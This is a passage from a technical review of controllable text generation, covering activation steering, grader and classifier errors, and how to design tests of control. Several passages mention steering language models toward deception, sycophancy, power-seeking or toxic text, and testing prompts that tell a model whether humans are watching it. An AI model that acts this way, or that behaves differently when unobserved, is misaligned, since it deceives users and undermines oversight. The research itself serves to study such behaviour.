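When the model processes a new input, the program adds the vector at the same layer, multiplied by a strength λ:

h′ = h + λv

A negative strength makes the attribute less likely.

Activations have thousands of components, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first pair gives (3, 5) with the attribute and (1, 4) without it, a difference of (2, 1). The second pair gives (4, 1) and (2, 2), a difference of (2, −1). The average difference is v = (2, 0). Adding v at a strength of 1.5 changes an activation of (0, 3) to (3, 3). Averaging cancelled the differences in the second component, which varied at random between the pairs, but it would not cancel an irrelevant difference that recurred in most of them.

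### How much steering an unlikely attribute needs

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering adds the same amount to the log odds of an attribute in every context:

log odds with steering = log odds without steering + aλ

Here a is a constant they estimate from the model's behaviour. If aλ = 3, steering multiplies the odds by about 20. The table shows the effect on attributes with different starting probabilities.

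| Probability without steering | Probability when aλ = 3 | aλ needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0 |
| 5% | 51% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 17% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6.9 |

By this account, a vector can shift the log odds by the same amount in every setting and still fail nearly every request for a very unlikely attribute. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a similar formula for a simplified model. In that model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the strength, much as weighted decoding does.

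Bigelow and colleagues tested their equation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using yes-or-no questions about five personas that the model seldom adopts, such as psychopathy and narcissism. The equation's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. They report similar results for attributes the model already favours, such as an interest in science.

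Stronger steering can make up for a low starting probability only while the equation holds. The equation held up to a steering strength of about 3 for three of the personas and 1.5 for the other two, and beyond some point steering stopped having a predictable effect. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The researchers also fitted the equation to averages over many questions, which can follow a smooth curve even if the results for individual questions do not.

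### Individual questions and changed prompts

Tan and colleagues studied individual questions from 40 datasets, most about a model's personality, opinions or goals, using two older chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers, which equals the log odds of one answer over the other. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the "steerability". For example, if the difference rises from −2 to 4 over that range, steerability is 2. A low starting probability can reduce the share of successful requests, but it does not by itself lower steerability.

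Steerability varied widely, even within a dataset. In several datasets, steering moved the answers to almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. In a dataset about accepting a change to neutral goals, most questions had similarly high steerability. The questions in a dataset about short-sighted rewards fell into two separate groups, which an average would not show.

Some of the apparent success came from the answer format. The researchers had balanced the training pairs so that the wanted answer was A as often as B and, where relevant, "Yes" as often as "No". Even so, steering worked better towards B in one dataset and towards A in another, and generally towards "Yes" than "No". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but little in others. A test in which the wanted answer was always "Yes" would therefore tend to overstate control. Correcting for a model's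 ordinary preference for "Yes" would not fix this, because the bias is in how strongly the model responds to steering.

Tan and colleagues tested whether steering vectors still work when the prompt changes. They added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as telling the model that humans were or were not watching it, and applied vectors made under a different prompt. Many vectors transferred well. The rank correlation between a vector's steerability in the original and changed settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, so vectors that worked well in the first setting usually worked in the second. But average steerability fell after the change, and some vectors lost much more than others, especially on Qwen.

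Tan and colleagues divided the steerability of each transferred vector by that of a vector made in the new setting. This ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved more differently in the two settings, with rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. They see this as a problem because developers often want behaviour that a model does not normally show, and they say vectors generalise less well in those cases.

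The evidence for that conclusion is indirect because the correlations describe how much a prompt changes the model's behaviour, not how unlikely the wanted behaviour is. Even an instruction that encourages the behaviour makes the two settings different. The ratio can also fall because a vector made in the new setting works unusually well there.

### From answer letters to free text

Steering a model towards answer A or B on a multiple-choice question is useful only if it also changes what the model writes. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) made vectors from multiple-choice questions for behaviours such as extraversion, honesty and power-seeking in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. On new questions in the same format, steering produced more of the wanted answers at strengths up to 2 on Llama 3 8B and up to 6 on Llama 3 70B.

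The researchers then wrote 540 more realistic questions about nine behaviours. Half asked for a choice in ordinary prose, and half were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. The 70-billion-parameter model graded each answer for the behaviour and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two scores. Steering had no obvious effect on the combined score, except perhaps a faint one between strengths of −2 and 2.

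Hao and colleagues conclude that steering does not work well on unfamiliar inputs. But they took a vector from answer letters and used it to steer whole sentences, so their test changed the format as well as the questions. Steering may also have worked for some behaviours without this being visible in the published averages. The test does not show whether steering fails on unlikely attributes, because the researchers did not compare questions by how the unsteered model answered them.

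They also report that the larger model stayed coherent at higher strengths, but its general knowledge declined more. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, vectors made from 89 pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 3.7 percent at a strength of 2 and lowered the larger model's by 8.4 percent. Vectors made from a single pair lowered the smaller model's score by 31 percent and the larger model's by 60 percent.

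Steering does work in some free text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using 13 Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They made each vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts and usually tested it on 250 documents. Steering changed the summaries' topic, sentiment and reading difficulty at every model size. The table gives the average sentiment of news summaries from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where 0 is neutral.

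| Method | Negative request | No request | Positive request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| Steering, strength 1 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| Steering, strength 2 | −0.55 | −0.08 | 0.79 |

Steering clearly beat prompting only at the higher strength, and prompting caught up on larger models. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but steering beyond a strength of 2 made them much worse. The steered models first invented facts to suit the request, such as positive events missing from the article, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the attribute.

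Braun and colleagues also measured quality by similarity to a human summary, which should fall somewhat even when steering works. But the text also became more repetitive and less fluent by measures that need no reference, so steering did reduce its quality.

Combining prompting and steering gave the strongest control. With an encouraging prompt, a steering strength of 0.5 shifted the sentiment of Gemma 12B's summaries about as far as a strength of 1.5 did without one. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' account, in which steering and examples in the prompt both add to the log odds. Because the prompt produces part of the shift, the steering can stay weak enough to avoid degrading the text.

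### Rare and specific requests

Toxicity was the exception in the summarization study. The models' ordinary summaries were almost never toxic, and Llama 8B's stayed that way until the steering strength reached 2. Stronger steering often produced only strings of toxic words. On Llama 3B, combining a prompt with moderate steering produced toxic summaries without a complete loss of quality.

Developers had trained these models not to write toxic text, and Braun and colleagues attribute the models' resistance to steering toward it to that training. But toxic text also seems far from the models' default output, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of its rarity from that of the training.

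Steering can still work on behaviours that developers discourage. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and graded the results out of 100. For undesirable behaviours such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), steering averaged 71.3 and prompting 69.4. For personality traits, the scores were 90.8 and 87.9. Steering scored far lower than prompting at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a general tendency but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate someone. Steered answers were also less relevant to the question, with an average relevance score of 44.0 across all behaviours, against about 80 with prompting.

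SteerEval, the benchmark Xu and colleagues used to compare prompts with steering vectors, also varies how specific a request is. A first-level request might be to express enthusiasm. The second level specifies a manner, such as celebratory emphasis, and the third an exact expression, such as the word "hooray". Each level has 24 attributes, with 30 test questions for each attribute. The table shows Gemma-2-9B's combined scores on the benchmark, out of 4, averaged over language features, personality and sentiment. "Average difference" is the method described above, and "trained vector" is RePS, which learns a vector from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

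| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Average difference | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering matched prompting on general aims, but the simple vector did no better than chance on exact expressions. The other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern.

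Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to specificity. Rarity is another possible explanation, since the unsteered model almost never used the exact expressions. Comparing attributes at the same level of specificity helps to separate the two. Among general aims, Gemma's unsteered answers scored only 0.45 for the requested personality traits and 1.40 for the requested sentiments. With the simple vector, personality scored 3.16 and sentiment 2.79. Qwen's results were similar, and on Llama the two kinds of attribute scored almost the same. Moderately unusual attributes were therefore no harder to steer towards than more common ones, but this evidence is limited to eight attributes of each kind and doesn't cover expressions as rare as "hooray".

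### The same vector in suitable and unsuitable contexts

A more direct test keeps the wanted attribute fixed and changes the context. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) did this with single words in *AutoLexSteer*. They built vectors from lists of clues like those in a word-guessing game. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they contrasted clues such as "teller" and "account" with clues such as "bonds" and "reserve". For each of 15 target words, they wrote 50 sentence openings of each type. A language model graded the change towards the target word on a scale from 0 to 2.

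| What the opening suggests | Example when the target is "bank" | Average score, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The target word | depositing a paycheck | 1.28 |
| A related word | moving public reserves | 0.66 |
| An unrelated word | booking a vaccine appointment | 0.18 |

The score fell sharply as the target became less suitable, which is what the log-odds equation would predict for a constant push. Some of the first score may be coincidental, because the researchers kept an opening only if the model already produced the intended word in at least three of five attempts. But a cruder vector scored only 0.43 on the same openings, so the model's default word probably does not explain most of the first score.

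Wang and colleagues regard the low score on unrelated openings as desirable. They wanted a vector that would replace "treasury" with "bank" and leave "clinic" alone, and "bank" rarely makes sense as the place for a vaccine appointment. They also used the same steering strength for all the openings, chosen to limit damage to the text. Their experiment shows that a vector at that strength has less effect in an unsuitable context, but it doesn't show that a stronger one would fail there.

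To remove coincidental matches, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, paired 150 attributes with 50 prompts and discarded every pair in which the unsteered answer already had the attribute, such as a formal tone in a summary of an academic paper. They generated 1.4 million answers using three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, two kinds of vector and many steering strengths. They counted an answer as successful if it had the attribute and still responded coherently to the prompt.

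Success rates for the six combinations of model and vector ranged from 11 to 23 percent. These figures appear to include steering strengths that were much too low or too high, so a developer who chose the strength carefully would get a higher success rate. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters had the lowest rates, from 7 to 15 percent, while rates for discourse features such as asking a clarifying question ranged from 13 to 30 percent. This agrees with SteerEval's finding that exact expressions are hard to control, and coincidental matches cannot explain the gap between surface and discourse features here.

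Excluding those matches still does not show whether steering fails more often for less likely attributes. An attribute missing from one unsteered answer might appear in a third of further unsteered answers or in none. Sorting the requests by how often the attribute appears without steering would allow that comparison.

### Predicting which requests will fail

Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. It compares activations with and without steering over the first six generated tokens. They scored it with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall, weights the three outcomes equally and has a maximum of 1. For vectors made by averaging differences, it scored about 0.80 on familiar attributes and 0.72 on new ones. It wrongly predicted that steering would be too weak in 20 to 37 percent of the cases where steering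 succeeded, its most common error in those cases.

Developers can use these predictions to choose a strength for each prompt. Testing up to 20 of the most promising strengths found a successful one for about 98 percent as many requests as an exhaustive search, while generating 11 percent as many tokens. However, the classifier's inputs do not include the attribute's probability without steering, so its accuracy does not show how much that probability matters.

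*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests a way to predict how well steering will work before trying it. The method applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and measures how often this gives the correct next word. Across 24 sets of simple completion prompts, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering across five models. Steering towards a continent raised the target answer's probability by 0.77 on Llama 8B. For questions about odd and even numbers, the increase was usually below 0.01.

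Billa always steered towards an answer that belonged to other prompts, so the requested answer never suited the context. Steering still worked in some cases, which suggests that how a model represents an attribute can matter more than whether the attribute suits the prompt. His tests covered only single-word answers, and in longer text an unsuitable word also has to fit what follows.

The vector's training data may also help predict when steering will be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) found that, across 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2-7B-Chat, steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions and when the vector clearly separated examples with and without the behaviour. Bas and Novak found no relationship in their free-text test between the size of the average difference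 and steering performance (r = −0.05). Their measure may have been less useful because the two groups can overlap despite a large average difference if the examples vary a lot.

An attribute may still be steerable even if one vector for it fails. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of attributes seemed unsteerable until slight changes in which tokens and layers were used to make the vectors. However, when Tan and colleagues repeated their search over layers for the worst datasets, the best layer hardly changed and steerability stayed low.

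## Classifiers and judges that fail on unusual text

Researchers mostly use classifiers and language models to grade controlled text, and both can misjudge text unlike their training examples. Suppose a model asked for a disgusted reply to the breakfast menu answers that some people cannot stand the smell of eggs. A classifier trained on everyday dialogue, where breakfast comes up mostly in cheerful conversations, may label the reply as happiness, so it counts as a failure. The classifier may also accept "disgusting eggs disgusting" because it contains the right word. Grading errors can therefore explain part of a drop in accuracy on unusual requests, and text that would not convince a reader can still score high.

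Only a large grading error could account for the biggest drops. On DuLemon, CTRL's score fell about 20 points more with swapped emotions than the loss of chance matches would explain. To cause that whole gap, the classifier would have had to reject almost a third of the replies it normally accepts. It was about 95 percent accurate on human replies, but nobody checked its accuracy on replies generated with swapped emotions, and classifiers sometimes do get that much worse.

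### How prompts change the text a classifier sees

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, explain why a classifier can do well in its own tests and still fail when it guides a language model. They study filtering, in which a program generates several texts and keeps one that the classifier accepts. For a prompt h, the texts it should return follow

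P(text | h, attribute) ∝ P(text | h) × P(attribute | text)

The first factor changes with the prompt, because each prompt brings out different text, while the second factor, the true relationship between a text and its attribute, stays the same. Developers have to estimate that relationship with a classifier, which is accurate only on text like its training data. If rude posts on a forum tend to contain grammatical mistakes, a classifier trained there can learn to rely on those mistakes. It will then fail to flag a well-written insult from a language model.

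In their first, extreme case, the researchers trained BERT, a language model often used for classification, to recognise toxic (rude or disrespectful) comments from a news site. They used GPT-3 to add grammatical mistakes to the toxic comments, which averaged 6.1 errors, compared with 1.8 in the others. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to make grammar a more useful clue. In the test set, they used GPT-3 to add mistakes to the harmless comments instead, and the classifier was right 6 percent of the time.

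Their remedy, invariant learning, trains a classifier to do equally well on several groups of data. One version minimises

Σ R_e + β × variance(R_e)

where R_e is the classifier's loss on group e and β sets how much differences between groups matter. A clue that works better in one group than in another makes the losses unequal, so training discourages it. When the researchers grouped the comments by their number of mistakes, the best accuracy was still only 16 percent.

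Usually nobody knows which misleading clue to group by, so Zheng and colleagues propose destroying the meaning of each comment, for example by scrambling its words or keeping only information about it, such as which social groups it mentions. They train a simple predictor on what remains and group the original comments by its predictions.

One test used about 2,000 texts written by GPT-3. Half continued sentences from the web, and the other half responded to prompts asking for a controversial or hateful remark by someone in a given profession during a heated conversation. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier designed for online forums, agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.36 on the web prompts and only 0.15 on the profession prompts. Unclear cases don't explain the decline, because the human annotators agreed with one another much more on the profession prompts (0.72 against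 0.36 on a related measure). For instance, people labeled as toxic a librarian's remark that someone's beliefs were "misguided and harmful to society", but the classifier scored it 0.11 out of 1.

The remedy did little here. When the researchers chose β using only training data, no version improved significantly on ordinary training. When they chose it using labelled GPT-3 texts, the best version cut the loss on the profession prompts from 1.02 to 0.69, which they report as a significant improvement. But a classifier that assigned every text a 50 percent chance of being toxic would also score 0.69, assuming the usual natural logarithm. F1 rose only from 0.14 to 0.18, so the classifier had become less confident in its mistakes but not much better at finding toxic text.

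### When one classifier labels, selects and grades

Using the same classifier at every stage, as Zhang and colleagues did with DASC, hides the classifier's mistakes. If it labels sarcastic replies as happy, the model learns to write sarcasm when asked for happiness, decoding favours sarcastic replies, and the final evaluation counts them as successes.

Classifier errors matter more for rare attributes when the classifier also selects the replies. Suppose a model gives a disgusted reply one time in fifty, and the classifier accepts 90 percent of disgusted replies and 10 percent of all others. Out of 1,000 replies, it accepts 18 of the 20 disgusted ones and 98 of the other 980. A program that samples until the classifier accepts a reply therefore returns a disgusted one only 16 percent of the time. For an emotion that appears in half of the model's replies, the same procedure succeeds 90 percent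 of the time. If the same classifier then grades the selected replies, both sets score 100 percent, even though their true success rates differ by 74 points.

A separately trained grader helps more when its mistakes are independent of the first classifier's. With the same error rates and independent mistakes, it would score the disgusted set at 22 percent, close to the true figure. If it had learned from similar data and also accepted half of the first classifier's mistakes, it would score the set at 56 percent.

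*Mix and Match* (2022) treats high accuracy on the guiding classifier as expected and also reports scores from external classifiers. *Attribute Alignment* (2021) found that two sentiment classifiers trained on different datasets gave similar results, but both datasets are film reviews, so the classifiers may share mistakes. The researchers could not train an external topic classifier because no other dataset had the same topics.

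Classifiers can also fail on new combinations of attributes. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the classifier that guided PPLM predicted emotion and act as a pair and could not handle pairs missing from its training data, so the researchers trained it on the test data as well. Even with that advantage, PPLM matched 51.6 percent of the emotions on unseen pairs, compared with 50.4 percent for the original DialoGPT with no control.

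Classifiers tend to give garbled text default labels, so *The Illusion of Control* added Claude Opus 4.7 as a second judge. Claude graded 20 texts from a method that works backwards from a classifier. Nine were loops or jumbled words, and the other eleven resembled city news, television writing or essays.

### Graders that need no reference

*CTRLEval* (Ke, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) grades text using a language model's word probabilities, without training a classifier. To grade sentiment, it adds "It was ___." to the text and compares the probabilities of "good" and "bad" in the blank. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the text scores 0.75 for positive sentiment. The result depends on the wording, so *CTRLEval* averages over 72 versions for sentiment and 32 for topic, giving more weight to versions in which the label words are more probable.

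The CTRLEval paper compares its metric with two BERT classifiers, using human ratings of 1,320 texts from four controlled generation systems. The topic classifier was 92 percent accurate on its own test set, but its scores for the generated texts had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the human ratings. The CTRLEval metric reached 0.40 for topic and 0.30 for sentiment. People rated how well each text fitted the requested attribute on a five-point scale, so these correlations are not directly comparable with accuracy, but they are low for graders used to decide which system is best.

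MAE (Multiple Attribute Evaluation), introduced by Zeng and colleagues, gives the language model T5 a sentence to complete, which says that the emotion, act or persona controls the response. The score is the probability T5 assigns to "yes". Unlike CTRLEval, MAE also trains a few vectors that it places before the text. The table gives correlations with human ratings. The usual measure is a classifier for emotion and act, and sentence similarity for persona.

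| Attribute | Usual measure | CTRLEval | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Dialogue act | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Facts about the speaker | −0.07 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

MAE did best overall but depends on its trained vectors. Without them, its correlation with the act ratings was −0.28, and rewording the sentence lowered its correlation for emotion from 0.37 to 0.04. MAE needs no reference responses, but it does need training, so its accuracy may also drop on unfamiliar text. The human ratings are biased too, because the instructions reserved the top score for replies with clear attribute words. A grader that relies mainly on such words would agree well with the human ratings and score subtle replies too low. Neither study compared agreement on suitable requests with agreement on unsuitable ones.

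### Language models as judges

GPT-4 did much better on the persona statements collected by Liu and colleagues. On 1,200 statements, its labels had an F1 of 96.3 percent against those of crowdworkers. However, F1 can be high simply because most answers are "yes". If 85 percent of the statements supported the requested opinion, a judge that always answered "yes" would score 92 percent. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.81 overall but ranged from 0.43 to 1.00 across opinions. The opinion with the lowest kappa, a preference for larger government, still had an F1 of 94.6 percent.

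The sample was also easier than the full set of statements. The researchers left out ambiguous statements and those from two of the seven models, which sometimes strayed from the topic. They asked crowdworkers to explain any label that differed from GPT-4's, which may have discouraged them from disagreeing with it. The crowdworkers agreed much less with one another, with kappas from 0.06 to 0.59 depending on the opinion, so the human labels were also an uncertain standard.

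GPT-4's mistakes often involved statements that mentioned both sides. One statement supported citizenship for undocumented immigrants, but only after a rigorous background check and a significant fine. GPT-4 attributed it to a supporter of citizenship, while the crowdworkers thought a supporter of stricter enforcement was more likely to have written it. A persona with an unexpected opinion could easily produce such mixed statements. However, Liu and colleagues report agreement by model and by opinion, without separating congruous from incongruous personas.

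Later evidence on style is mixed. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) found that GPT-4, and methods that combine several measures, correlated strongly with human judgments of style in English. The best measures also did well in Hindi and Bengali, though with larger gaps in performance. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) used a harder task. One model wrote two texts for the same assignment, one with a sample of the wanted style and one without, and the grader had to identify the text written with the sample. In one comparison, accuracy fell to 0.536, barely above random guessing.

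A swapped-attribute test requires much the same skill, since the outputs come from the same model and context and differ only in the request. But the low score may be due to the model rather than the grader. If the model didn't follow the style sample, the two texts would have had no difference in style to detect.

### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

If researchers know how often a grader errs, they can correct its score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from disease screening:

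true accuracy = (observed accuracy − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of real successes that the grader accepts, and f is the share of failures it accepts. Researchers estimate both by having people label some of the outputs.

The example below starts with a grader that has s = 90 percent and f = 30 percent on ordinary requests. In the second column, the model does worse on unusual requests and the grader's error rates stay the same. In the third, the model does as well on unusual requests as on ordinary ones, but the grader misses more of the successes and accepts fewer of the failures.

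| | Ordinary requests | Unusual requests, same error rates | Unusual requests, new error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Successes accepted (s) | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Failures accepted (f) | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Observed accuracy | 78% | 54% | 50% |
| Corrected with the ordinary error rates | 80% | 40% | 33% |

In the second column, the true score drops by 40 points but the grader's score drops by only 24, and the correction recovers the 40-point drop. In the third column, the true score does not drop, but the grader's score drops by 28 points and the correction increases this error to 47.

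The uncontrolled baseline also needs to be corrected for classifier error. With the ordinary error rates, a model with a true accuracy of 80 percent and a true baseline of 40 percent would have observed scores of 78 and 54 percent. Its baseline-corrected control would be 0.67 if calculated from the true scores, but 0.52 if calculated from the observed ones.

Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the grader's error rates stay the same even if the proportion of successes changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the formula while changing only the proportion of successes and found an average bias below 0.007. Unusual requests could change the error rates too, because they change the text itself.

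Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real case in which a judge's error rates did not carry over from one model to another, though it involves exam answers rather than attributes. Gemma 3 answered 76.6 percent of biology questions correctly, and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8 percent. A language model judged each answer from its reasoning, with the final choice removed. It accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's, and so scored Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen. Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates widened the gap to 33 points. Some of the rejections may be fair, since a model can reach the right answer by poor reasoning, but correcting with another model's error rates causes the same problem either way.

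Using each model's own error rates in the formula gave an interval too wide to be useful. Fiedler had more success with a method that starts from human labels of each model's answers and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. That method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8.

Human labels on the unusual outputs are therefore hard to avoid, and many may be needed. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, which uses the error rates from the first column above and an observed accuracy of 30 percent, narrowing the 95 percent interval to ten points takes about 200 labels. Estimating error rates separately for eight emotions at that precision would take about 1,600. The swapped test on DuLemon produced 800 replies per method, so the same number of labels would have let people grade every reply from two methods.

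## How to design and report the test

A test of control should start from the requests the system will receive. A chatbot may have a component that chooses an emotion to suit each conversation, as Zhang and colleagues assume, or it may have to adopt whatever tone a user asks for. Before seeing any results, researchers should state which case they mean and estimate how common each kind of request will be.

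Researchers pair each context with several attributes and mark the pairs whose attribute appears in the reference response. They remove or flag requests that no sensible response could satisfy, then run the same model with and without the requests and grade both sets of outputs.

### Choosing and weighting the requests

Each context should be tested with the attribute of its reference response and with several others. It helps to choose contexts so that every attribute is equally common among the references. For example, if there are 100 contexts for each of four emotions and each context is tested with all four, every emotion makes up a quarter of the 400 matched requests and a quarter of the 1,200 unmatched ones. A larger share of rare emotions then can't explain a lower score on unmatched requests, as it might for the results on DuLemon.

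A reference shows only what one person wrote, so a requested attribute that is missing from it may still suit the context. He et al. reduced this problem by excluding entities that appeared in the article's first three sentences, as well as those in the reference.

Some researchers may object that unmatched requests are unrealistic, because the attributes requested in actual use will usually suit the context. Reporting the two kinds of request separately answers this objection, since readers can then combine the scores to fit their own case:

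expected accuracy = w × matched accuracy + (1 − w) × unmatched accuracy

Here w is the share of requests that will match. A model that satisfies 91 percent of matched requests and 56 percent of unmatched ones would score 84 percent if four-fifths of requests matched, and 65 percent if a quarter did. The baseline's score needs to be computed with the same weights.

Chang and colleagues weight every rewriting goal equally, which suits a study of what a model can do. A forecast of how often a product will satisfy its users needs weights based on how people use the product.

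### Requests that no good response could satisfy

Sometimes a model fails a test because the request was unreasonable. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) described a social situation to Gemma-3-27B and checked whether its translations had the formality they expected. They expected strangers on a public forum to address each other formally. Gemma's translations were formal in 89.8 percent of cases in Hindi but only 7.4 percent in German, although all of its German translations were formal when the prompt explicitly asked for formal language.

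The expectation was wrong, because German speakers usually address strangers online informally. Merx and colleagues replaced the forum with a professional conference, which raised the rate of formal translations to at least 77.5 percent in every language. They reported both versions.

To catch such cases, people should rate every request before they see any outputs, because raters who have watched several systems fail may mistake a difficult request for an impossible one. They only need to decide whether a sensible person could respond to this context with this attribute. For the breakfast menu, they would probably accept disgust and might reject fear. The researchers should decide in advance how many raters must reject a request before they remove it, and report how many requests they removed.

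Using human performance as a ceiling is a stronger check. Writers receive the same contexts and requests as the model, and graders judge all the replies without knowing whether a person or the model wrote them. If the graders find the requested emotion in 90 percent of the human replies, a model that scores 88 percent has little room to improve. The other 10 percent includes graders' mistakes as well as writers' failures to convey the emotion.

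In *CoCoA-MT*, Nădejde, Currey and colleagues (2022) built a feasibility check into their dataset. They asked professional translators for a formal and an informal translation of each English sentence, and kept only the sentences that received both. Every remaining request is therefore feasible, but the dataset can't show how often requests in actual use are infeasible.

Chang and colleagues assumed that their goals were feasible. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one, as they did, partly checks this assumption, because a single success proves that a goal is possible. But a model can fail 128 times at something a person could do, so its failures don't show that the goal is infeasible.

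### The baseline and the grades

The uncontrolled baseline should differ from the controlled system only in the request. For a prompted model, researchers delete the request from the prompt. For weighted decoding, they set the control weight α to 0. For control codes, they fine-tune the same model on the same data without labels. They keep all other decoding settings the same and score every baseline output against every request for its context.

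Adding any instruction may change the output. In *Beyond Prompt Adherence*, Zhou and Wu (2026) tested three systems that generate speech in a described voice, comparing each output with a neutral one from the same system, with the same speaker, text and random seed. In some systems, even a meaningless description shifted several acoustic measurements. For the same reason, a nonsense request would be useful in tests of text generation.

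Zhou and Wu also measured side effects. When they asked CosyVoice3 for a deep voice, 84 percent of its outputs moved in the expected direction. Only 32 outputs moved by more than the usual variation between random seeds, and 30 of those also changed substantially in some other respect, which a single grade for depth would not have shown.

Researchers should grade generated text separately for the requested attribute, fit to the context, fluency and side effects. They should also report how many outputs pass on attribute, fit and fluency together. The attribute grader should choose a label without seeing the request, so that a vague resemblance to the requested attribute doesn't count as success.

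Quality ratings can depend on whether the judge sees the instruction. Merx and colleagues had a language model rate how well translations preserved the meaning of the source. Giving the translator an instruction about audience and tone raised the French rating by 2.4 points out of 100 when the judge also saw the instruction, and lowered it by 2.3 points when the judge did not. They checked the judge's ratings against people's only when the judge saw the instruction, so it is unclear which result is more accurate.

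### One reference for each attribute value

Similarity to the reference is not a valid measure of quality when the reference lacks the requested attribute, because following the request lowers a model's score and ignoring it keeps the score high. Zhang and colleagues left BERTScore out of their swapped test for this reason.

The same thing happens in translation. Merx and colleagues found that their instructions lowered scores on ChrF++, which compares short sequences of characters with the reference, by 3.7 to 11.1 points in five languages. Yet their judge generally preferred the translations made with instructions. The researchers suspect that the references were too formal for some of the informal requests.

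Datasets with one reference for each attribute value avoid a mismatch between the requested attribute and the reference. In CoCoA-MT, the German translation of "Could you provide your first name please?" begins "Könnten Sie" in the formal reference and "Könntest du" in the informal one. Researchers can compare each output with the reference that has the requested formality.

Overall similarity is still a weak measure of control, because the translators changed as little as possible when they turned the formal version into the informal one. The two German references have a BLEU score of 75.1 against each other. CoCoA-MT therefore measures control with the phrases that translators marked as formal or informal. A program labels an output formal if it contains a marked formal phrase and no marked informal one, and informal if the reverse is true.

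The uncontrolled model writes one translation for both requests, so its formal and informal scores add up to 100 percent. The table shows results on customer-service calls, a kind of conversation that was not in the controlled models' training data.

| Language | Formal, no control | Formal, requested | Informal, no control | Informal, requested | Baseline-corrected control, both requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
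| French | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 0.12 |
| German | 82.5% | 97.8% | 17.5% | 45.0% | 0.43 |
| Italian | 6.4% | 98.5% | 93.6% | 96.5% | 0.95 |

Customer service usually calls for formal language. All three models would score about 98 percent on a test that requested only formal translations, even though the French model has hardly any control over formality. Part of its failure comes from the unfamiliar type of conversation, since the French model satisfied 61.9 percent of informal requests on conversations like those in its training data.

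These percentages exclude translations that contain either no marked phrases or marked phrases of both kinds. *Attribute-Controlled Translation with Preference Optimization* (Jauregi Unanue, Sadoughi and colleagues, 2026) also reports a strict score that counts such translations as failures. Under strict scoring, one fine-tuned model's accuracy on CoCoA-MT fell from 96.6 to 68.7 percent, and the uncontrolled model's fell from 50 to 28 percent. The fine-tuned model's baseline-corrected control fell from 0.93 to 0.57.

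The strict score is probably too low, because a translation can be formal without using any of the marked phrases. When Nădejde and colleagues compared the program with human labels, it recognised only about 64 percent of the formal and informal translations. Excluding outputs can be just as misleading. MT-GenEval, a similar benchmark for grammatical gender, counts a translation as correct if it has no word of the wrong gender, so an empty output scores 100 percent, as Merx and colleagues point out.

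The test should also measure the quality of the controlled translations separately. IWSLT's *Special Task on Formality Control for Spoken Language Translation*, a 2022 competition, scored formality on 600 sentences per language pair but measured general quality on other texts, translated without a formality request. Its quality scores therefore can't show whether an unusual request damages the translation.

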